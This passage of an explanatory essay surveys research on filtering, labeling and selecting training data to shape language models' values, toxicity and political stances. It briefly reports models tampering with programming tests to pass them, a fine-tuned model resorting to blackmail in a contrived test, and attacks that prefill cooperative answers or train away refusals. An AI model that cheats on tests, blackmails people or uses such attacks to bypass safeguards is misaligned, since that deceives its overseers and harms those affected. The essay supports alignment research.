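An obvious reply is that developers can't avoid choosing, as Solaiman and Dennison said about values. Even an unfiltered archive of the web isn't neutral, because it overrepresents people with the time and means to write online. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable and that no collection of text suits every purpose. They ask developers to state what they selected for and why, to examine what they excluded, and to test filters for common biases. The objection that selection passes on raters' tastes is also much weaker when the standard is external, such as a unit test, because a program can't pass by sounding familiar, even if the test is incomplete.

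For other tasks, explicit criteria can help if raters understand them in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Averaging their scores then combines ratings of three different qualities. Developers can easily test a criterion by giving raters a few items twice, or in different words. Similar checks work for models. The Zephyr judge that preferred scrambled stories as more creative chose the intact story 88 percent of the time when asked which was better.

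Larger panels mostly reduce random error. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured how reliably people rated the same material, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. A single rater of text scored 0.24, which the paper classes as poor. Three or four raters together reached moderate reliability, and about nine reached 0.74, close to the level the paper calls good. But if all nine shared a bias, their average rating would still contain it, with less random error.

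Reducing shared bias requires different kinds of raters, and even that has limits. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public website, run by the French government, where people compare chatbot answers in French. The site reaches people whom English-language ratings miss, but the style of an answer still sways their votes, and faster answers may seem more reliable. Members of one community may also disagree. The three native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues largely agreed on whether a text sounded like a native speaker's, but showed no agreement on whether it reinforced stereotypes.

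The timing of the wider panel's input also matters. Liu and colleagues tried to remove an existing political lean by training models further on a balanced set of answers. Ordinary imitation brought the models back to about even. Preference optimization on the same set left them close to their original lean, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to become balanced. For certain models, no mix of answers restored balance under some training sequences that included reinforcement learning.

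## The view that models should also learn from bad examples

Adding answers from the other side is one way to correct a one-sided training set. People who hold the fourth view would also train models on text that raters consider bad, as long as labels or later training teach the model not to imitate it.

The main argument for this view is that a model trained only on polite conversation has little chance to learn what an insult is, especially one that contains no rude words. It may then produce one by accident, or fail to notice one in a user's message. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects.

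A second argument is that filtered models lack context for bad behavior they discover during training. Suppose a model learning to program could pass a test by tampering with it. If its pretraining text never discussed this trick, the model may take longer to discover it. But once it does, and training rewards it, the model has less basis for understanding that people consider this cheating, and may draw a worse lesson about what behavior its developers want. The experiments so far test recognition much more directly than they test this prediction.

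Supporters conclude that developers should label bad text instead of deleting it. The model can then learn both what people sometimes write and what other people think of it. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples of AI behavior to unfiltered text helped far more than removing discussion of AI, which fits this view in one respect.

### Conditional training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested the best-known way to do this, conditional training, on models with 124 million parameters. It has four steps:

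1. A program splits each document into sentences, and a classifier scores every sentence. In the toxicity experiment, the score was the probability that the sentence was toxic.
2. The program puts a "good" marker before each sentence that passes a threshold and a "bad" marker before the others. It leaves 1 percent of sentences unmarked, so that the model can still handle ordinary text.
3. The model trains on everything, markers included, by predicting the next token as usual.
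4. When someone uses the model, the software starts its text with the "good" marker.

Only about the least toxic 5 percent of sentences got the "good" marker, so many of those marked "bad" were harmless.

In the notation used earlier, and ignoring the influence of preceding sentences, a model that learned this perfectly would write sentence x after the "good" marker with probability:

p(x given "good") = p(x) ÷ (share of sentences marked "good") if x passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise

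Top-q selection with the same threshold produces this same distribution. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, labeling and deleting would therefore lead to the same behavior. Any advantage of labeling has to come from what a real network learns from the other 95 percent of sentences, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts, and then uses to write good ones.

The formula also shows that labeling doesn't remove the raters' biases. If the classifier mistakes a dialect for toxic language, the model will avoid that dialect after the "good" marker, just as a model trained on filtered data would.

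A forum post about the work, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), compares the method to a quantilizer, because training doesn't reward the model for raising a score that is already good enough. But the quantilizer's limit on harm would apply to each sentence separately, so it would weaken over a long text.

### Labeling compared with filtering

For comparison, Korbak and colleagues also trained models on only the best-scored quarter of documents, repeated four times so that every model saw the same 3.32 billion tokens. They compared the methods on three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows a style guide.

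The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about 13 times lower. Filtering came first or second on every task and beat conditional training on Python style. But on personal information and Python style, the filtered models lost the most general ability of any method, judging by how far their output distribution was from that of a much stronger model. Reward-weighted regression scored only slightly better than ordinary pretraining and caused a large loss of ability.

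The comparison isn't quite even, because the filter scored whole documents and kept 25 percent of them, while the labeling method scored single sentences and marked about 5 percent as acceptable. This difference partly reflects an advantage of labeling, since a filter can't easily remove single sentences without leaving gaps in the documents. But some of the difference in toxicity may come from labeling's stricter threshold.

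Korbak and colleagues also found that labels worked better when the model saw them from the start. On personal information, where a lower score is better, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in about the last tenth. The forum post explains this with the "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning good behavior is easier than forgetting bad behavior, but acknowledges that the evidence for it is not strong.

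The labeled models were also harder to provoke when another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would make them misbehave. Their scores for toxicity and for revealing personal information stayed up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models, but were still rising after the tenth round. The labeled models also still tended to write toxic text when started with the "bad" marker. A developer could delete that marker before release, but the model would keep what it had learned.

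The same classifiers and rules produced both the labels and all these scores, so the experiment shows that models can learn what those tools measure. It is weaker evidence about values, because a model can avoid rude words, email addresses and badly formatted code without any moral judgment.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues tested whether toxic text can help even without labels. They start from the idea that a concept often corresponds to a direction in a network's internal activity. A network usually has more concepts than dimensions, so some of these directions have to overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with those for unrelated concepts, a developer who suppresses toxicity will disturb the others too.

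The researchers measured a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept, from 0 (perpendicular directions) to 1 (the same or exactly opposite directions). In a toy network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, adding examples of rare patterns made them less entangled. The researchers expected the same for toxicity in a real language model.

They then trained a series of models with about a billion parameters on clean text from C4, a filtered web collection, and toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points, training each version twice.

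Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements. To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activity of each attention head (a component that moves information between words). The probes' average accuracy at identifying toxic text was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the clean one. But the 25 percent model had more heads whose probes were very accurate, and these are the heads a developer would use to control toxicity.

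To control toxicity, the researchers used steering, which shifts the activity of the 30 most accurate heads away from the direction for toxicity while the model writes. They gave each model 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, and an automatic tool rated the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100. They also measured prediction loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means the model has become worse at predicting language.

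| Model | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean text, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean text, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean text, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
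| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Training on 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. Weak steering more than halved the 4chan model's toxicity on both tests, while the clean model improved much less.

The advantage is less clear when the developer is willing to steer strongly. Medium steering worsened the 4chan model's predictions about as much as strong steering worsened the clean model's. At those settings, the 4chan model was less than half as toxic as the clean model on the first test but slightly more toxic on the second.

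With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10 percent of the training data. At higher shares it rose again but stayed below the clean model's level. The researchers don't treat 10 percent as a general rule and recommend finding the best share by experiment.

Pretraining on 4chan text also helped other methods of reducing toxicity, though to different degrees. After preference optimization, the toxicity score on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model with 10 percent 4chan text. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 39.3 and 37.6. The researchers also tried two methods that add a toxicity label to each pretraining text. In this study, weak steering of the 4chan model worked better than either method on both tests.

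With strong steering, adversarial prompts designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the 4chan model. The difference is 15 prompts out of 200, which could be chance.

The experiment was small, with models trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, compared with up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3. All the toxic text came from one unusual forum. Toxicity is also largely a matter of how people speak. Someone can describe a cruel plan in polite language, so these results don't show that reading about fraud or cruelty would make a model easier to train to be honest or kind.

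### Writing safety verdicts into the text

A newer method trains the model to label its own writing as safe or unsafe. In conditional training, a marker before a sentence indicates what kind of sentence the model should write. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, put the label after the text instead. They split each pretraining document into passages of around 100 words and used a small safety classifier to assess each one. They then inserted the label "safe" or "unsafe," along with the type of harm if there was one. After each "unsafe" label, they added an end-of-text marker so that the model would learn to stop there.

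The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models this way on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and added similar verdicts to the fine-tuning answers. Ordinary safety training alone made models refuse almost all direct requests for harmful help. The verdicts helped when an attacker tried to get around the refusal, for example by writing the first words of a cooperative answer and letting the model continue. The model trained with verdicts gave in less often than either an ordinary model or SafeLM, a model of the same size whose developers had filtered and rewritten unsafe pretraining text.

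Li and colleagues invented a set of drugs and effects to find out why filtering might not be enough. They classed a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects. They classed answering the reverse question, "Which drug leads to heart failure?", as harmful, because the answer could help someone poison another person.

They trained small models on several versions of this world's text. One version left out every sentence that went from a harmful effect to its cause. Another rewrote those sentences as warnings. The last had the same content as the filtered version but added safety verdicts. The table shows how often two kinds of attack got a harmful answer:

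| Training text | Attacker writes the first words of the answer | After further training on harmless data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful sentences rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, with safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model was never trained on an answer to the harmful question, but it could often infer one by reversing a fact it had learned. Removing every mention of harmful effects almost completely prevented this, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73 to 54 percent. With verdicts, accuracy was 75 percent.

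This is good evidence that safe text can teach unsafe abilities. It is weaker evidence against filtering, because the most successful model used filtered text as well as labels. The models had only 135 million parameters, and the world had much simpler rules than real medicine. The attackers could send the model prompts or training data but couldn't access its weights directly, so the results don't show how well the verdicts would hold up against attackers who could.

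### Unsafe pictures from a filtered collection

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found a similar limit to filtering in models that generate images. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on different versions of a collection of about 8 million images. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe content such as violence, nudity or hateful imagery.

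The researchers trained a model on a set with no images that their safety classifier had labeled unsafe, but the classifier still labeled 16.6 percent of the model's pictures unsafe. They then tried a stricter filter, removing every image that any of four classifiers had flagged. This discarded 14.7 percent of the collection but lowered the rate only to 13.6 percent. They think much of the remaining problem comes from the model's ability to combine things it has learned. For example, a model that can draw a knife and a frightened person can probably draw someone being threatened with a knife.

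Filtering also seemed to leave the model more vulnerable to later changes. Further training on a small set of entirely safe photographs raised the fully filtered model's unsafe rate by 8.7 percentage points, the largest increase of any model trained at that scale.

In other respects the study supports filtering. The unsafe rate rose to 20.6 percent when 1.2 percent of the training images were unsafe, and to 26.4 percent when 9.6 percent were. Removing unsafe images had no measurable effect on picture quality. The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to a rate of 20.6 percent in a collection of 8 million and 26.2 percent in a collection of 1 million. A developer who can't find every unsafe image can still lower the unsafe rate by adding safe ones.

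The difference hardly mattered for people who used the models normally. About 1 percent of the pictures generated from safe prompts were unsafe, whatever the training set contained.

### Whether very large models need filters

Filtering for quality removes far more text than filtering for safety, and Mohri and colleagues argue that sufficiently large models would perform better without quality filtering. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The first kept only English, the second dropped repetitive pages, and the third dropped pages with fewer than two common English words such as "the." The fourth applied all of DCLM's cleaning rules, and the fifth applied the whole DCLM process.

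They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped, and compared the best result each version could produce with any amount of compute. In models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions. In the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking the versions made with the first four filters.

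The test measured how well the models predicted other text from a cleaned web collection, educational pages and synthetic articles. Training on the unfiltered sample therefore made large models better at predicting even the kind of writing that filters are designed to favor.

Larger models could also learn from text much worse than ordinary web pages. The researchers added extra pages to the sample with their words in random order. This hurt the smallest model, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most amounts of scrambled text than with none. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "Paris" and "France" close together, so a model can still learn something from it.

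The computation needed grows quickly with the amount of text. For a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook the cleaned version after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. From this trend, Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens without a filter would become worthwhile at about 10³⁰ operations, around 2,000 times the largest training run for which they cite an estimate. This estimate is a long extrapolation, from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many, and it compares the raw text only with text cleaned by the rules, not with the output of the full DCLM filter.

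With ordinary amounts of training, filtering can still give much better results. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of German text. One model trained for a single pass on randomly selected web pages. Another trained for about 3.6 passes on 28 billion tokens that classifiers had judged coherent, informative and educational. The second model averaged 39.2 percent on six tests of knowledge and language, compared with 34.4 percent for the first. In further experiments, the advantage of filtered text lasted even after seven passes.

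Training on weaker text first didn't help. A model trained on random pages for the first half and the core for the second scored 37.6 percent, below the model trained only on the core. But the choice of filter mattered. Training on another research group's filtered German collection gave an average of 33.1 percent, worse than training on random pages.

The English and German results are compatible. Training each of these German models took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly one five-billionth of the threshold Mohri and colleagues give, and they expect filtering to remain important when computation is limited.

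Neither study measured values. Learning to predict cruel text may help a model recognize cruelty, but it could also make the model better at producing it. Mohri and colleagues also warn that some bad text, such as well-written pages that repeatedly give the wrong capital of France, would harm even a large model. They found few such errors when they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Pages that supported the correct answer far outnumbered those that contradicted it. Showing that persuasive bad advice is equally rare would be much harder, because many moral questions have no agreed answer to check against.

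### What filtering does well

People who favor filtering reply that a model still learns the content of examples labeled as bad. If it learns how to make a weapon from text labeled "dangerous", the label may only make it refuse to explain. Someone with a copy of the model can often remove that refusal with a little further training.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering gives more lasting protection. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which made up 8.4 percent of the main pretraining documents. In another version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase of training and restored some of the harmless ones. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject,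 with no measured loss of other abilities.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about biological threats, over ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining could resist. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still not much training for a determined attacker, although good training material would be expensive to collect. Filtering gave no protection when someone supplied the missing information in the prompt, because the models could still read and use it.

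Rathi and Radford (2026) addressed the recognition argument directly in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed either whole medical documents or only the medical words and phrases in them. For their largest, 1.8-billion-parameter model, removing words and phrases had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of only about 30.

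They then trained these models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model that had never seen the medical words refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. This suggests that a model doesn't have to know a subject to refuse questions about it. However, the model trained without medical documents did worse than both, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

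Rathi and Radford think the successful model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This is enough to refuse a whole subject, but not to make distinctions within it. Models trained on filtered text had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, for example. The same method wouldn't work for toxicity, because a toxic sentence can consist entirely of familiar words.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between knowledge and propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. Precise technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a developer can remove most of its sources. Rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no special facts, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. They also tested another group's models and found that those trained on text filtered for harmful content were not consistently harder to corrupt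 with further training than those trained on unfiltered text.

This distinction is still a hypothesis, but it fits most of the results above. Values are much more like propensities than technical facts, so the success of filtering in biology and medicine gives little reason to expect filtering to remove bad values too. A developer could reasonably delete instructions for making a weapon and still keep, and label, the arguments people have made for using one.

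## Whether ratings of quality track values

Labels and filters both depend on a score, and the scores developers use mostly measure quality. People who think good examples teach good values assume that highly rated behavior also tends to express good values, while those who think selection passes on raters' tastes assume that it tends to express the raters' opinions. Both assumptions require quality to correlate with values, because selection can shift a trait in the training data only to the extent that the ratings vary with it.

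### Stances that come from the demonstrations

Bhatia and colleagues tracked how models' stances changed at each stage of post-training. They started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They fine-tuned each model separately on WildChat and Alpaca, two popular sets of demonstrations. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers written by another OpenAI model.

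The researchers saved copies of each model during training and measured each copy's stances with the 550 questions described earlier, on topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. To check GPT-4o's labels, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro label 25,000 of the answers, and the two models agreed 93 percent of the time.

The models' stances changed early in fine-tuning. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, and this probability was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

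Both changes match the data. Most of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined, 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent discussed the issue in a balanced way. The model had therefore learned to avoid the subject more than to weigh both sides.

Developers mainly use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions on immigration. The stances came from the older models that wrote the answers. A developer who picks a skilled writer for the demonstrations also picks that writer's opinions, even if nobody rates those opinions.

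In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for much larger models. They gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions behaved much alike when they faced ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and chances to cheat on a programming task. The team doesn't claim this of other companies' models.

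### What preference training adds

Preference optimization uses ratings more directly. Bhatia and colleagues continued training their fine-tuned models on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of answers. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style, so training on them should do little to change a model's stances.

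The researchers compared three algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains the model to score well on a reward model and penalizes it for moving far from the starting model. DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the reward model and makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, using the starting model as a reference. SimPO (simple preference optimization) uses no reference model and mostly stops adjusting once the preferred answer is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin.

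The table shows how training on UltraFeedback changed the probability of each stance, in percentage points:

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Immigration | Oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |
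| Climate action | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Climate action | Neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | −1 | +10 | −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which fairly describes PPO's effect on views on abortion but not the results on climate change. SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points, nearly twice as much as Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

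Neutral answers became less common in all nine comparisons. UltraFeedback's ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and a refusal is rarely helpful. Preference training may therefore have partly reversed the tendency to refuse that the model had learned from WildChat. If so, the model began to express more opinions because the ratings favored answers over refusals, regardless of the opinion expressed.

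To find out what happens when the two answers clearly disagree, the researchers built their own dataset. They took 9,453 prompts from the two standard datasets and had another model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version the opposing answer was. The next table shows how much the favored stance gained in the smaller Llama model, after fine-tuning on WildChat:

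| Topic | Favored stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Climate action | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

DPO moved the model much further with these pairs than with UltraFeedback. On abortion, it could turn a mostly neutral model into a strong supporter or a strong opponent, depending only on which answers the researchers had marked as better. The results for the other two algorithms, PPO and SimPO, are less clear, because both raised support for climate action more with UltraFeedback than with these pairs.

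Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to how the algorithms work, such as PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. They confirmed that a weaker penalty allows larger shifts. But they followed the usual advice for each algorithm, so DPO's learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) was 20 times that of the other two. Some of DPO's greater effect may come from this higher rate.

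PPO also changed stances a lot in a model first tuned on Alpaca. Training that model toward opposition raised its opposition to climate action by 42 points and to progressive economic and social policies by 54 points. The paper lists identical changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model in this test, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which model the figures belong to.

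### Whether raters are indifferent to opinions

The small difference in stance between preferred and rejected answers doesn't show that raters ignore opinions. Raters can choose only between the answers they see, so if both come from models with similar views, even a very partisan rater will have to choose based on style.

Quality scores can favor one political side. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that all of the ordinary open reward models tested scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. The researchers then trained new reward models on datasets about truthfulness, after checking these for explicitly political content. In 11 of 12 cases, the new models also scored left-leaning statements higher, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

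A score intended to measure truth can therefore vary with political stance. The two sets of statements may differ in accuracy or wording, or the variation may come from something the reward models learned in pretraining. The effect on a model trained with such a score would also depend on how often its candidate answers differed in political stance.

### When removing bad examples doesn't remove a trait

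Even a rating that identified values perfectly might not be enough, because a model doesn't just copy the mix of behavior in its data. In a follow-up study, the Google DeepMind team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to them. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model tended to resort to blackmail in a contrived test and to doubt that the year was 2026. These traits were largely absent when the team instead used the original Olmo 3 answers, which came from two other developers' models.

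The team then looked for the examples responsible. For blackmail, these seemed to be 540 prompts where at least one of the models had answered by playing a role. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo 3's removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The date confusion followed the same pattern, with 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date.

Filtering failed here even though the researchers had found the right examples. The remaining answers still came from Gemini, and they apparently showed enough of its habits for the model to learn the removed behavior anyway. The team doesn't know which features of those answers were responsible. Adding good examples of what to do instead may work better for developers than deleting bad ones.

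It is also hard to tell which examples will cause a problem. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked leading models to read part of a dataset and predict whether training on it would increase a fault such as deception or flattery. On a test where half the correct answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Fable 5 51.0 percent, no better than chance. A system that combined ratings of the data with information about the model and the type of fault was right 69.7 percent of the time.

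The researchers used this system's ratings to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a common set of chat demonstrations. In most cases, models trained on the rest chose fewer bad options in a multiple-choice test. But in an audit of open conversations, they did little better than models trained on all the data. Since the benefits were uncertain even for a filter that selected directly for values, a filter that selects for quality probably has an even weaker effect on conduct.

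### Quality filters and harmful text

Pretraining filters score far more text than any group of raters could, and developers sometimes hope that a quality filter will also remove harmful text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested whether quality filters do this on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They looked at sentences that mentioned a person listed in Wikidata, a public database, and identified harmful ones with two lists of offensive words and three toxicity classifiers. They then applied two quality classifiers similar to the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, one with Wikipedia as the model of good writing and the other with OpenWebText, a collection of pages Reddit users had recommended.

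The OpenWebText classifier removed 45 percent of all sentences but left 69.3 percent of those the other methods had flagged as harmful. This was worse than chance, since random removal would have left 55 percent, and it made flagged sentences about a quarter more common in the remaining text. The Wikipedia classifier removed 15 percent of all sentences and left at least 90 percent of the flagged ones, also slightly worse than chance.

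However, a flagged sentence isn't necessarily harmful. One of the lists includes the word "slave," so it would flag a serious article about the history of slavery. The toxicity classifiers also disagreed. One flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that another flagged. Some of the flagged sentences that passed the quality filters may have been good journalism about unpleasant subjects.

The stricter word list used to filter out harmful text removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women but only 2.3 percent of the mentions of Western men, partly because many of its words concern sex. A harm score can therefore correlate with who appears in a text, just as some quality scores correlate with dialect.

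### Removing noise instead of finding good text

It may seem strange that a classifier trained to recognize good writing would keep so much bad material. Nait Saada and colleagues offer an explanation. A classifier that separates its reference set from ordinary web text as well as possible gives each document x the score:

score = share of x in the reference set ÷ (share of x in the reference set + share of x in web text)

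A document can score well because it is typical of the reference set or because it is rare on the web. Suppose encyclopedia entries make up 10 percent of the reference set and 5 percent of the web, while worked math problems make up 1 percent of the reference set and 0.1 percent of the web. The entries score 0.67 and the math problems score 0.91. A strict filter would keep the math problems and drop the entries, although the entries are ten times as common in the reference set.

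The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top fractions of a web collection. Stricter filtering generally made the models better at answering science exam questions, but with most reference sets it eventually made them worse at predicting the reference documents. With two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted those documents worse than models trained with no filter.

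Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the method works mostly by removing noise, such as badly formatted or uninformative pages. In one experiment, they built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set scored 50.1 percent on a test, while a model trained on web pages that a classifier chose for resembling the set scored 53.8 percent.

This weakens the case for filtering as a way to teach values. If a developer used the letters of admirable people as the reference set, the filter might mainly remove spam and then select for whatever distinguishes letters from web pages, which could be something trivial like length. With the OpenOrca reference set, whose documents are shorter than most web pages, the classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. The bias disappeared only when the researchers also trained the classifier on ordinary web pages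 of similar length. The classifier didn't have this bias with another reference set, KnowledgePile.

A document's style can change its score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing what they said. Three classifiers then scored both versions for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. The average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and about 5 to 7 percent of the documents went from failing to passing the usual threshold. Using one of the classifiers, the researchers found the effect in all 26 subject areas they examined.

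Some of the rewritten documents may have been clearer and better for learning, but a filter could still accept a cruel argument written like an encyclopedia and reject a kind one written like a chat message.

### Direct tests of political and moral change

A filter could still shift a model's values by accident if people who write in the favored style also tend to share certain opinions. There seems to be no published experiment that tests this directly by filtering one collection of text for quality at several levels of strictness, training a model on each version, and comparing the models' political or moral stances.

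The closest evidence comes from a comparison of training datasets. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from six datasets used to train open models. They used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither, and to identify its stance on eight policy issues such as migration and social welfare.

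| Dataset | Stage of training | Documents with a political leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile | Pretraining (Pythia) | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining (Falcon 2) | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining (Olmo 3) | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining phase (Olmo 3) | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3 demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.6% | 6.28 |
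| Olmo 3 preference pairs | Preference optimization | 2.3% | 4.46 |

Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 are the most useful datasets to compare, because the same developer filtered Dolmino 3 more strictly for quality. The balance between left and right is almost the same in both. All four pretraining datasets also lean in the same direction on the eight issues, with an average correlation of 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation has only a limited effect on overall political content.

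However, a high correlation can hide changes in how strong the leanings are. If a filter doubled every leaning, the correlation would still be perfect. The two least curated datasets, The Pile and RefinedWeb, differed significantly from the Olmo 3 pretraining data in the strength of their stances on foreign policy and economic policy. The datasets also draw on different sources, so filtering may not have caused these differences.

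The fine-tuning data contain fewer political documents, but those documents are much more one-sided. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that demonstrations strongly affect stances. Across the eight issues, the stances in a dataset had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of the model trained on it. Ceron and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't prove that changing the data would change the model by a similar amount.

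Other experiments did train models on filtered and unfiltered text but measured something else. In *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on data that varied in age, source, and quality and toxicity filtering. They found a trade-off between benchmark scores and the risk of toxic output, and the effects of each type of filter weren't predictable from the characteristics of the text.

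Tice and colleagues measured conduct and personality, but their filter removed discussion of AI rather than low-quality text. Once they had added good examples of AI behavior, filtering improved conduct at most marginally and made little difference to personality traits.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A fairly simple experiment could show whether selecting for quality shifts values. Researchers would collect ten answers to each of several thousand prompts from people with a wide range of backgrounds and opinions. Raters would score the answers for quality alone. The researchers would then make three training sets from the same prompts, one with the best-rated answer to each, one with the worst-rated, and one with an answer picked at random. They would fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each set and compare the models' answers to questions like Bhatia and colleagues'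 550.

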